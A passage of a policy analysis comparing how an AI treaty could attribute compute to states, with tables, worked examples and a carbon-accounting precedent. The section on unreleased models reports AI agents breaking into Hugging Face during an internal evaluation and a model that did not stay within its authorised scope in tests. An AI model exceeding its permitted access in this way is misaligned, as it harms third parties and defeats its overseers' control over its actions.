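Relying on traffic figures from Moonshot's own service could badly distort the shares. Suppose Chinese users made up 80% of the traffic on that service but only 40% of K3's use worldwide. China would then have twice the charge it should. Other countries could avoid the charge by running downloaded models on local servers, which is much easier than moving a data centre or a company's headquarters.

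Open weights cause less trouble for the authority version, at least before release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that under the AI Act, an open-source licence exempts a provider from some paperwork only if the model has no systemic risk. If K3 counts as a systemic-risk model and Moonshot makes it available in the EU, Moonshot must meet the full set of duties. The Commission could fine Moonshot, but an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies already downloaded.

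Resale also hides where users are. Suppose an Indian software company builds a customer-service program on Claude and sells it to shops in Kenya and Vietnam. Anthropic's records show a customer in India. Unless the Indian company reports where its own customers are, India gets the charge for use in Kenya and Vietnam. If Anthropic and the Indian company both report the same conversations, the treaty body counts them twice. The chain may include several more companies, each with a commercial reason to keep its customer list private.

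European law handles resale fairly well because it doesn't need to count where a model is used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model's provider keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. A treaty could use the same principle to let Kenya put its questions directly to Anthropic. Kenya would still have to find out that the shops' program runs on Claude, but the seller could be required to disclose this.

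### Models that were never released

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO. They ran on two OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). OpenAI had released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public only days earlier.

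Nobody outside OpenAI could buy the research model, so a rule based on sales would have attributed it to no state, and no government could have used the rule to ask about it beforehand. The same applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI trained but did not put on the market. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

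The formula for the burden version gives no result for such a model, because it would divide zero use in each state by zero use worldwide. A treaty could instead add up all of a developer's compute, including the part spent on unreleased models, and divide the total among states according to their use of the models it does sell. This would account for all the compute, but Indian ChatGPT users would increase India's charge for a model that OpenAI had judged unfit to sell to them, and India would still have no way to ask what went wrong with it.

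For the authority version, lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act already reaches. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached a real company's systems, which suggests that the exclusion should not protect OpenAI. But OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, so it could argue that this was a laboratory test that failed rather than a real-world one.

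The Commission interprets the Act broadly. It told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of the model's large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, until the model is retired. On this view, the AI Office has a claim to authority over the earlier development of a model that eventually goes on sale in Europe. The claim is weaker if the model is never sold there, because the Act applies to providers that place models on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, since the Act is a law about products.

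The Commission's FAQ also applies the Act to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for ChatGPT might be covered even if nobody outside OpenAI uses it. A model built and used only for research experiments probably would not be, because Article 2 excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings that would bring internal models under the Act and examines the objections to them, including the research exception. Andrš also concludes that companies can't assume their in-house models are exempt.

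If the broad reading prevails, the Commission could demand information about such a model and fine the company for failing to control it. But its power to take a model off the European market would have no effect on one that isn't on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests regulators could require safeguards during testing, such as restrictions on internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

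A treaty could settle the legal argument by attaching the duties to the start of training instead of the first sale. Market states would then have a right to know about models that might later reach them, but they would still need someone to tell them that training had begun. Before a model has customers, the governments best placed to find out are those of the developer's home state and the state where the chips are running.

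## Who carries more and who carries less under each rule

The United States would have by far the largest total under both the territorial and the chip-ownership rules, and its share would differ by only a few percentage points between them. The UAE's total could differ by a factor of five between the same two rules. Most importing countries would have totals near zero under every rule except the deployment-market rule.

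### The five groups compared

The table's burden marks apply if the treaty limits compute, and its authority marks apply if the treaty lets the responsible state demand information, inspect, or refuse a run or a release. Both kinds of mark are relative to the same state's position under the other rules, so they can be read across a row but not down a column. For example, a high burden for a Gulf state is far less compute than a high burden for the United States. The marks are judgements based on the definitions and the available figures.

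| | Territorial rule | Company-nationality rule | Chip-ownership rule | Deployment-market rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of compute. Burden high, authority high | 6.1 million H100-equivalents at five laboratories. Burden high, authority high | Above 75% of compute. Burden high, authority medium | About 10% of ChatGPT's users (with Canada), nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue. Burden low by users and high by revenue, authority medium |
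| China | About 10% of compute. Burden medium, authority medium | 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Burden high, authority high | Just over 5% of compute, without smuggled chips. Burden medium, authority medium | No figure. Burden medium, authority medium |
| EU | Under 5% of compute. Burden medium, authority medium | No figure. Burden low, authority low | No figure. Burden high, authority high |
| Gulf hosts | No figure. Burden high, authority medium | No figure. Burden low, authority low | No figure. Burden medium, authority low | No figure. Burden low, authority low |
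| Importing countries | Zero for most, 1.6% of compute for India. Burden low, authority low | No figure. Burden low, authority low | About 11% of ChatGPT's users for India. Burden high, authority medium |

The columns differ in date, unit and coverage:

- The territorial shares for the United States and China cover computing power supplied from 2022 to mid-2026. The EU figure comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which gives the United States 75% and China 15%. Those match the 2025 cluster data, so the EU figure is probably from 2025 too.
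- The company-nationality figure for the United States is for December 2025 and includes compute that serves users. China's covers every kind of Chinese user. Epoch AI measured no laboratory outside American ownership, so the column gives no world shares.
- The ownership shares are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other" owners, which is where European, Gulf and Indian companies would be.
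- The deployment-market figures measure users in early 2026 and revenue in 2025, not compute. They cover one company each.

The single row for the Gulf covers projects with different terms. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* found that American partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia vary widely in how much operational control the United States has and how much sovereignty the host keeps. The United States can also influence where data centres are built, whatever a treaty provides. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that future export controls could limit where it or its partners build them, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*.

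The results also depend on the unit of measurement, and H100-equivalents measure only peak performance. Epoch AI has an alternative index that estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. By that index, Nvidia's Blackwell chips had about 73% of the world's capacity in mid-2026, compared with 50% by peak performance (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026)). Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy the best Blackwell chips, so a treaty that used the index would probably lower China's territorial share. It would also give more weight to the Blackwells that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the index measures capacity to serve finished models, so it is a poor unit for a treaty that counts only development.

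### China's 10% and 5%

China's share is about 10% by location and just over 5% by ownership, but the difference comes from the data rather than the rules. The location figure runs to mid-2026 and is meant to include every chip that ends up in China. The ownership figure stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points. Applied to the same dataset, the two rules would probably give China similar totals, since Chinese companies presumably own most of the chips in China. The table therefore gives China the same marks under both rules.

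The totals would diverge if Chinese companies bought many chips for their own data centres abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for US licences to install 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. If BIS had approved them, the chips would have been attributed to China under an ownership rule and to the three host states under a location rule.

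Renting has a similar effect under the company-nationality rule, and here each estimate comes from a single dataset. ChinaTalk now estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, down from more than a third in its April estimate. If Chinese users account for all the compute in China, a fifth abroad makes China's total 25% higher by nationality than by location. A study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, implies a difference of 28%. It estimates China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them in foreign clouds (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*). Both estimates are newer than the table's figure of 2.8 million, which gave a difference of more than 50%.

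The difference is larger for frontier development alone. Chips rented abroad tend to be in bigger clusters than domestic ones, and in ChinaTalk's model they make up a third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models. China's total would be 50% higher under a nationality rule than under a location rule. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

The change would affect Malaysia most, because three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

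### Does the American share stay near 70%?

Under two of the first three rules, it does. The United States has 72% by location and more than 75% by ownership.

Nobody has published world shares of compute by company nationality, so we can only partly test that rule. The five American-owned laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then, but that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The laboratories' share is therefore 31% of the chips sold, and 38% or 51% of those running. Other American companies use much of the rest, for instance to choose what people see on social media, but nobody has estimated how much. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents leave at most 86% of the 20 million for everyone else, so the American share of all compute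 could be anywhere between 31% and 86%.

The range is narrower for a treaty that covers only frontier developers. If the five laboratories' compute is added to all the compute available to China, the American share is 69%. That is probably too low as a comparison of the two countries, because much of the Chinese compute is unrelated to frontier models. The Institute for Progress gives the United States about 16 times as much training compute as China, or 94% of the two countries' total. Including developers elsewhere would reduce both percentages somewhat. Classifying Google DeepMind as British would have a larger effect, cutting the 69% to 51%.

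Under the deployment-market rule, the American share depends on whether the treaty counts users or revenue. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, so counting users would attribute about a tenth of OpenAI's development to the United States. But Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports from a confidential copy of the company's filing that nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from the United States. That share is only slightly below the American share of compute by location.

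Some of this contrast comes from comparing two companies, but Anthropic's own figures show a similar one. Almost 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025 (Reuters, *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, 2025). If a treaty split all of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents among states by consumer use, about 240,000 would count against the United States, compared with about 790,000 if it split them by revenue. Consumer use leaves out the businesses that provide most of Anthropic's income, so neither number fully measures demand.

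The market rule changes the American share a lot if the treaty counts users, but hardly at all if it counts revenue and other developers resemble Anthropic. DeepMind's nationality and the choice between counting users and counting revenue matter more to the American government than whether a treaty counts by location or by ownership.

### What changes for Gulf hosts and importing countries

The preliminary chip deal between the United States and the UAE shows how much more a Gulf host has at stake. A May 2025 draft would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there (Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025)). Middle East Eye reports the same split in the agreement the two governments signed.

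If the American companies own the chips at the sites they run, the territorial rule would add 500,000 chips a year to the UAE's total, while the chip-ownership rule would add only 100,000. G42 received no chips under the first batch of licences, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025), so that batch would have added to the UAE's total only under the territorial rule.

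Even G42's one-fifth share would be large for a small country. Fortune reported that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the lifetime of the broader deal. Europe had the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, assuming it hosted 5% of the world's compute.

Most importing countries have no such decision to make. Only 32 countries have data centres capable of advanced AI development and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

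India is the importing country with the most to gain or lose from the deployment-market rule. In February 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users in India, about 11% of the world total. OpenAI's managing director there says India now has more weekly users than any other country and that the number has doubled since January (杨, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, 2026). He gave no new total (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). If the January number was close to February's, India now has about 200 million weekly users, or a fifth of a worldwide total of around a billion.

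Applying those shares to the illustrative 870,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI's development would have raised the amount attributed to India from about 97,000 to about 174,000 within a year, without any decision by the Indian government. Attribution by revenue would give India a much lower figure, because few Indian users pay.

India is also becoming a host for data centres, which would raise its territorial total. OpenAI has arranged for 100 MW of capacity there through HyperVault, a subsidiary of the Indian technology company TCS, with an option to expand to 1 GW.

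### One invented developer under four rules

The published figures don't follow any one company through all four rules. An invented developer makes the comparison easier. It is American and uses 100 units of compute, all of it for development:

- 60 units run in the United States, 20 in the UAE, 10 in the EU and 10 in Japan.
- American companies own 70 units' worth of the chips, an Emirati company 20 and a European company 10.
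- The United States provides 30% of its revenue, the EU 25%, India 15% and other countries 30%.

The deployment-market column divides the 100 units by revenue.

| State | Territorial | Company-nationality | Chip-ownership | Deployment-market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| UAE | 20 | 0 | 20 | Within "elsewhere" |
| EU | 10 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Japan | 10 | 0 | 0 | Within "elsewhere" |
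| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The amount attributed to the United States varies from 30 to 100 units for this single developer, much more than the national share does in the published data. National totals vary less because they combine many companies, so an American company that trains abroad can partly offset a foreign company that rents chips in the United States.

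Japan has 10 units by location and none by ownership, because American companies own the chips there. The UAE has 20 under either rule, assuming the Emirati company owns the chips at the Emirati site.

### Cuts, quotas and payments

Whether a state wants a high or low count of attributed compute depends on how the treaty uses the count. If the treaty requires every state to cut its count by 25%, a state with a count of 60 must give up 15 units, while a state with a count of zero gives up nothing. If the treaty instead lets total compute double and divides the new total into quotas in proportion to past counts, the state with 60 may add another 60, while the state with zero may add nothing.

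Both cases follow the same formula:

change in permitted compute = (new world total ÷ old world total − 1) × the state's past count

The expression in brackets is −0.25 for the 25% cut and +1 for the doubling, so a higher count means a larger loss when the total shrinks and a larger gain when it grows. Each cell below gives the result of the cut and then of the doubling, in units of the invented developer's compute.

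| State | Territorial | Company-nationality | Chip-ownership | Deployment-market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −15 / +60 | −25 / +100 | −17.5 / +70 | −7.5 / +30 |
| UAE | −5 / +20 | 0 / 0 | −5 / +20 | Not known |
| EU | −2.5 / +10 | 0 / 0 | −2.5 / +10 | −6.25 / +25 |
| Japan | −2.5 / +10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Not known |
| India | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −3.75 / +15 |

Of the four rules, the company-nationality rule is the worst for the United States under the cut and the best under the doubling. Under the deployment-market rule, India loses 3.75 units with the cut and gains 15 with the doubling. Neither treaty changes India's total under the other three rules.

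A zero would also limit India, though, because its allowance after a 25% cut would still be zero. Under the territorial rule, it would have no allowance for the OpenAI site that HyperVault is supposed to provide, unless the treaty gave every state a minimum. A country that has built little but expects to build a lot therefore has reason to worry about both versions. The UAE does too, because its deal with the United States set a negotiated number of chips for future years, and a quota based on past chips would probably have been much smaller.

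A quota that doubles a state's compute can also leave it with less than it would have had without a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Another tripling would take the United States from 60 territorial units to 180, which is 60 more than a quota of 120 would allow. Its government might see that as a loss, even though the quota allows growth.

If states could sell quotas to each other, a high count could earn them money. Under the deployment-market rule, India might sell its 15 extra units to the American developer, or offer them in return for safety reports. If states instead paid a fixed amount per unit into a common fund, a higher count would always leave them worse off.

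Cuts and quotas both start from a past count, so a government that expected either would have a reason to get more chips installed before the date of that count. If it expected to owe a payment based on the same count, it would have a reason to wait.

### Moving 20 units out of the treaty

Suppose the invented developer moves 20 of its 60 American units to a country that has not joined the treaty. Its total compute, customers and nationality stay the same. The result under the ownership rule depends on whether an American company still owns the chips or the developer rents replacements from a company in the new country, so the table shows both cases.

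| State | Territorial | Company-nationality | Chip-ownership, American owner | Chip-ownership, local owner | Deployment-market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 (was 60) | 100 | 70 | 50 (was 70) | 30 |
| UAE | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Within "elsewhere" |
| EU | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Japan | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Within "elsewhere" |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
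| Total counted against members | 80 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100, if all customers are in member states |

Under the territorial rule, the move cuts the American count by a third, from 60 units to 40, without reducing the developer's compute. If the treaty had required a 25% cut, the United States would have had to get down to 45 units, so the move alone would have put it 5 units under the limit. Under the company-nationality rule, it would still have 100 units and would have to cut the full 25 some other way.

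The move can also raise costs for states that had no part in it. Suppose the members share a $10 million inspection budget in proportion to their territorial counts. The UAE's 20 units go from 20% of the total to 25%, so its bill rises from $2 million to $2.5 million. The EU and Japan each pay $250,000 more, while the US bill falls from $6 million to $5 million. A fixed price per unit would avoid this but leave the inspectors short of money.

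The move does not change the count under the deployment-market rule, but that rule may leave some units uncounted from the start. If customers in non-member countries provide 10 of the 30 percentage points of revenue from "elsewhere", at most 90 units would ever have counted under the treaty.

For a developer the size of OpenAI, 20% of compute at the end of 2025 would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, probably with Chinese tenants, added about twice that much compute between January and October 2026. A non-member with data centres already under construction could therefore host that much relocated compute within a year.

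## What China and India asked for in carbon accounting, and what happened

The closest precedent for choosing between the territorial and deployment-market rules is the dispute over greenhouse-gas emissions from traded goods. UN climate negotiations use production-based accounting, which counts emissions in the country that releases them. A Chinese official in 2009 and an Indian minister in 2014 suggested that the countries buying the goods should be responsible for some of those emissions. Governments kept counting emissions by territory, mainly because a state that takes responsibility for foreign production will want power over it. The same reason applies to AI.

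### From territorial to consumption emissions

Consumption-based accounting starts with a country's territorial emissions and adjusts them for trade, as Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions* (2026) explains:

consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions embodied in exports + emissions embodied in imports

The emissions embodied in a product are those released in making it. Consumption emissions are territorial emissions minus those embodied in exports, plus those embodied in imports. IEEP (2026), a European environmental think tank, puts the EU's consumption emissions at 4.0 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, 21% above its territorial emissions, which must therefore be about 3.3 billion. Imports account for 1.4 billion tonnes, so exports must account for about 0.7 billion (3.3 − 0.7 + 1.4 = 4.0).

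The table compares the two counts. The 2012 shares come from Yeo's *India hints at new focus on consumption based emissions*. The territorial shares for 2026 come from the latest Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific estimate summarised in CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). The last column is a rough calculation.

| | Territorial, 2012 | Consumption, 2012 | Territorial, 2026 | Consumption, 2026 (rough) |
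|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26% | 22% | 32% | 27–29% |
| United States | 17% | 18% | 13% | About 14% |
| India | 7% | 6% | 8% | About 7% |
| EU | 12% | 15% | 6% | About 7% |

China's lower figure for 2026 comes from subtracting 1.8 billion tonnes, the gap between its territorial and consumption totals in 2019 according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists call for using consumption-based accounting of carbon emissions to increase fairness* (2024). The higher figure is based on *Fairness in Emissions Accounting* (Düvel and García-Portela, 2026), which gives China 8 tonnes per person by territory and 7.2 by consumption. The EU figure uses IEEP's 21%, and the American and Indian figures still use the 2012 ratios. The EU's figure has fallen since 2012 partly because Britain left.

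The four rank the same under both counts in 2012, and no share moves by more than four percentage points. Counting per person makes a much bigger difference. In 2012 consumption emissions were 18 tonnes per person in the United States, 5.8 in China and 1.5 in India, according to Yeo. The Global Carbon Project (2023) also finds that emissions per person vary more between countries than the gap between their two totals does.

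### What the two governments said

Li Gao headed the climate change department of China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. He spoke in Washington on 16 March 2009, nine months before the Copenhagen conference, where governments hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. IndustryWeek's *China Appeals to Exclude Exports in Climate Deal* (2009) quotes him as saying that responsibility for the emissions from making China's exports should fall on "the consumers but not the producers". IndustryWeek reports that he estimated these emissions at up to 20% of China's total, while Fox News gives his estimate as 15% to 25%.

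Li mentioned only subtracting the emissions embodied in exports. Full consumption-based accounting would also have added those embodied in China's imports. For the EU, subtracting exports alone would lower the total from 3.3 billion tonnes to 2.6 billion, but adding imports as well raises it to 4.0 billion.

He gave no details of how importers would take on the emissions, according to Dialogue Earth's *Importers “should pay for emissions”*, which summarises a Reuters report.

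India's suggestion was vaguer. In late 2014, shortly before UN talks in Lima, environment minister Prakash Javadekar said India would talk about "not only per-capita emission, but also per-capita consumption". Yeo took this as a hint that India wanted consumption-based accounting, but Javadekar may only have meant that people in rich countries consume too much. Consumption-based accounting would have lowered India's share of world emissions by only one percentage point, whereas any comparison per person made India look very good.

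The timing raised doubts too. The United States and China had agreed on emissions targets a few days earlier, leaving India without its usual ally in resisting binding cuts. Franz Perrez, Switzerland's chief negotiator, told Yeo that the idea could be a "stalling tactic". He doubted that India seriously wanted it, because it would affect trade.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences called for consumption-based accounting in a May 2024 report by scientists from several of its institutes and Tsinghua University. They found that the gap between China's territorial and consumption emissions had grown from 0.7 billion tonnes in 1990 to 1.8 billion in 2019. As one example, they cited the 250 million tonnes of net emissions that China bore in 2021 from trade in solar panels, which other countries use to cut their own emissions.

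Two of the report's figures for 2019 are hard to reconcile. It states that territorial emissions exceeded consumption emissions by 4.17 billion tonnes in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, while consumption emissions were higher by only 1.42 billion tonnes in OECD countries. The two gaps should be about equal, because one group's net exports of emissions are the other's net imports. The smaller figure fits better with the Global Carbon Project's finding that net transfers between the groups fell until 2015 and then stayed roughly flat.

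This is weak evidence that either government made consumption-based accounting a formal and lasting demand. Li made his request at a forum, Javadekar hinted at the idea before a conference, and scientists wrote the 2024 report, although they work at state institutions. None of these accounts describes a written proposal to the UN that a government kept defending from one conference to the next, which would be stronger evidence. By 2014, according to Yeo, few other developing countries had taken up the idea.

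### The replies from importing countries

The EU's chief climate negotiator, Artur Runge-Metzger, answered Li almost immediately. He pointed out that the EU also had major exporters but counted emissions where they occurred. If importers had to deal with the emissions from Chinese factories, he said, they would want "jurisdiction and legislative powers" to limit them, and he wasn't sure his Chinese colleague would agree.

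Li's proposal would have given importing countries the burden of the emissions without authority over their source. Suppose a German carmaker buys Chinese steel and the emissions count against Germany. The German government could tax the steel or tell the carmaker to buy elsewhere, but it could not order the Chinese mill to replace its coal furnace. Runge-Metzger argued that no government would accept responsibility for emissions without that authority.

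Greg Barker, then Britain's climate minister, made a similar argument to a parliamentary inquiry in 2012. He said it would be "well nigh impossible" to negotiate a global treaty based on consumption emissions. Britain could insulate homes and build wind farms, but in his view it could reduce the emissions from making its Chinese imports only by consuming less. That goes too far, since a British buyer can also choose a cleaner supplier. Still, the Chinese government has much more control over Chinese factories than Britain does.

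Barker's case was awkward to defend because, according to a research centre that Yeo cites, Britain's territorial emissions fell by 19% between 1990 and 2008 while its consumption emissions rose by 20%. The inquiry concluded that Britain was contributing to a net increase in global emissions.

The American replies were about trade. The day after Li spoke, the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, told a House panel that the United States might put a carbon tariff on countries without matching limits, according to Inside Climate News' *Talk of Carbon Tariff Upsets China and Worries Climate Experts*. *Protectionist Snares Along the Road to Copenhagen* (2009), a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, imagined how a protectionist might agree with Li. The protectionist could propose that the United States relieve China of its burden by bringing the factories home,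 or tax the carbon in Chinese goods at the border. The United States could also claim the same relief for its own exports and put off any climate policy until all countries had settled their emissions accounts.

### Whether exporters would have gained

Li assumed that China would be better off if importers were held responsible for the emissions from its exports. Steckel, Kalkuhl and Marschinski (2010) tested that assumption in *Should carbon-exporting countries strive for consumption-based accounting*, using a model of two countries and two goods. Each country has a fixed number of tradable emission permits. The factory needs a permit for every tonne it emits under production-based accounting, while the buyer needs that permit under consumption-based accounting.

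According to the paper, the choice makes no difference to either country's welfare once each has its permits. An invented example shows why. Permits cost $50 each, and a tonne of steel sells for $700, including the cost of carbon. A Chinese mill emits 2 tonnes of CO₂ to make it, and a Swedish mill emits 1.

| | Chinese mill | Swedish mill |
|---|---|---|
| The mill buys the permits | Receives $700, pays $100, keeps $600 | Receives $700, pays $50, keeps $650 |
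| The customer buys the permits | Receives $600, because the customer pays $100 for permits | Receives $650, because the customer pays $50 for permits |

The customer pays $700 in total in every case, because nobody would pay more for one tonne of steel than for another of the same quality. If the customer buys the permits, the Chinese mill has to accept a lower price, so it gains nothing from the change.

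The count does matter when governments use past emissions to decide how many permits each country gets. China's emissions in 2005 were 5.5 billion tonnes by territory and 4.4 billion by consumption, according to an earlier study cited by Steckel and colleagues. Under grandfathering, where each country receives permits equal to its past emissions, China would get permits for 1.1 billion more tonnes per year with the territorial count, which Li wanted to change. If countries with higher past emissions received fewer permits, China would do better with the consumption count. If every country got the same number of permits per person, the count would make no difference.

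Li's request therefore made sense only if he expected a treaty to require deeper cuts from countries with higher counts. The cuts and quotas for the invented AI developer followed the same pattern.

The authors acknowledge that the equal-welfare result holds only if every major emitter faces limits and carbon has a single world price. The Kyoto Protocol limited only developed countries, so a company could avoid its limits by producing elsewhere. They left open whether consumption-based accounting would control such leakage better. They preferred production-based trading for a future global carbon market because it would have lower administrative costs. Governments could still use consumption figures once, at the start, to decide how many permits each country should have.

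### The fairness arguments

Producers and consumers both cause the emissions from an export. The factory burns the coal, but it would not have made the product without a buyer. Düvel and García-Portela therefore reject the scholar Liu's view that producers are "obviously responsible", and look for a way to decide which side is more to blame.

They use two tests from moral philosophy, which hold a person morally responsible for emissions only if that person could have known about the harm and could have avoided causing it. They argue that people in rich countries generally know more about climate change and can more easily cut their emissions, since more of those emissions come from luxuries such as cruises and fewer from basic needs such as cooking. Consumption-based accounting assigns more emissions to rich countries, so on balance it comes closer to assigning emissions to the people responsible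 for them.

They call this a moderate defence. Consumption-based accounting tracks moral responsibility only as long as rich countries import more embodied emissions than they export, which is broadly true today. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks advising the G20, finds that most of the group's advanced economies are net importers of emissions and its emerging economies net exporters. A rich country that sold emissions-intensive goods to poor ones would be a counterexample.

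A national count also treats rich people in India and poor people in Germany as if they were average citizens. Düvel and García-Portela reply that each government can share out its burden more fairly at home, for example through taxes, but how fair the result is depends on the government.

The strongest argument for counting emissions where goods are made is that a factory owner can change the fuel, and the government where the factory stands can make the owner do it. Exporters also benefit from the trade. Ruth Wood of Britain's Tyndall Centre suggested to Yeo that export income might be one reason emerging economies had not pressed harder for the change. She added that the trade was mutually beneficial but the burden of protecting the environment fell unequally. Her view seems to favor sharing responsibility between exporters and importers, which neither method of counting does.

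It seems better to require whoever controls a factory to change it, and to have whoever consumes its goods pay for the change. Governments have found it hard to separate these two responsibilities in climate treaties because they have to use a single national emissions total for both.

### Why the territorial count survived, and what it left out

The territorial count probably survived as much for practical reasons as for fairness. A government can estimate its territorial emissions largely from what its own industries burn. To count by consumption, it also needs to know how foreign factories made its imports. Wood told Yeo in 2014 that the figures were improving but still uncertain. The data are now much better, and according to Our World in Data, countries without complete trade data account for only about 3% of the global total. But by the time the data improved, the negotiators had a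 working system, and Barker had warned that the talks were too slow and fragile to add another contested method.

Neither count covers emissions from international aviation and shipping, which Our World in Data includes in the global total but assigns to no country. These emissions were 2.8% of the world total in 2022, according to the Global Carbon Project, nearly as much as Japan's 3%.

A ship on the high seas is in nobody's territory, so a territorial rule does not clearly assign its emissions to any state for most of its voyage. Negotiators could have assigned them to the state that sold the fuel, the state where the ship is registered, the owner's home state or the destination of the cargo. Each choice would have burdened different countries. Singapore sells fuel to ships from all over the world, and Panama registers many ships that its citizens do not own. In Article 2.2 of the Kyoto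 Protocol, negotiators instead asked developed countries to limit emissions from international shipping and aviation through the UN's agencies for those industries.

Some supporters of consumption-based accounting hoped it would include emissions from aviation and shipping. Harjeet Singh of the charity ActionAid told Yeo that counting within national boundaries left them out. But the consumption figures also leave these emissions out of national totals.

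An AI treaty could have similar gaps, such as unreleased models under the deployment-market rule or chips in non-member countries under the territorial rule. The climate treaties show that governments can agree on a count with a known gap and leave the missing part to another body. But leaving a gap is riskier for AI, because a single unreleased model could do serious harm, while 2.8% of emissions can do only about 2.8% of the damage.

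### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, including steel, aluminium and cement. Li proposed that consumers take responsibility for emissions from the goods they buy, and the border charge partly does this. *Global trade in the energy transition* (2025), from the Energy Transitions Commission, an international coalition of companies, presents such charges in the same way.

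China opposes the charge. In April 2025 its climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, said that "recklessly" introducing a carbon tariff would burden companies and make it harder for developing countries to cut emissions, according to S&P Global. In the same report, S&P Global forecasts that China will export about 869 million tonnes of affected goods to the EU between 2026 and 2040, 42% of it related to iron and steel.

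India's steel and aluminium makers also face the charge. India's sales of chemicals, textiles and petroleum products to the EU are much larger, and the charge could apply to them next, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Carbon Competitiveness*. In 2014, Perrez predicted that India would resist a carbon-based approach to trade.

The evidence suggests that China wanted importers to take the burden of emissions without gaining authority over the factories that produced them. Li asked importers to take the emissions but said nothing about giving them a say over Chinese factories, and China objected when the EU used its power over its own market to put a price on those emissions. Javadekar's remark was too vague to show whether India wanted the same.

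China's position is more consistent than it first appears. A border charge makes the importer pay, but the importer can then demand a lower price, as in the steel example. The Chinese mill then bears part of the cost, while the EU keeps the revenue. A Chinese official could say that Li asked consumers to bear the cost and the EU passed some of it back to producers. But consumption-based accounting with a carbon price would also have lowered the mill's price, which weakens this reply.

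The EU has also been selective. IEEP notes that the European Climate Law and the EU's emissions trading system are based almost entirely on territorial emissions. The EU charges for the carbon in imported steel but does not count that carbon under its own climate target. It has taken some authority over foreign production without counting the resulting emissions as its own, the reverse of what Li proposed.

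### The same formula applied to AI

The United States is a net importer of embodied emissions but sells AI models worldwide, so the consumption principle raises its carbon count and would lower its AI count. India is a net exporter of embodied emissions and uses mainly foreign models, so the same principle would lower its carbon count and raise its AI count.

The invented American developer has 60 units of compute in the United States and 40 abroad. It earns 30% of its revenue in the United States, 25% in the EU and 15% in India. If every data centre serves customers in those proportions, then under the carbon formula 70% of the compute in the United States, or 42 units, is embodied in exports. American customers use 30% of the compute abroad, which adds 12 units of imports.

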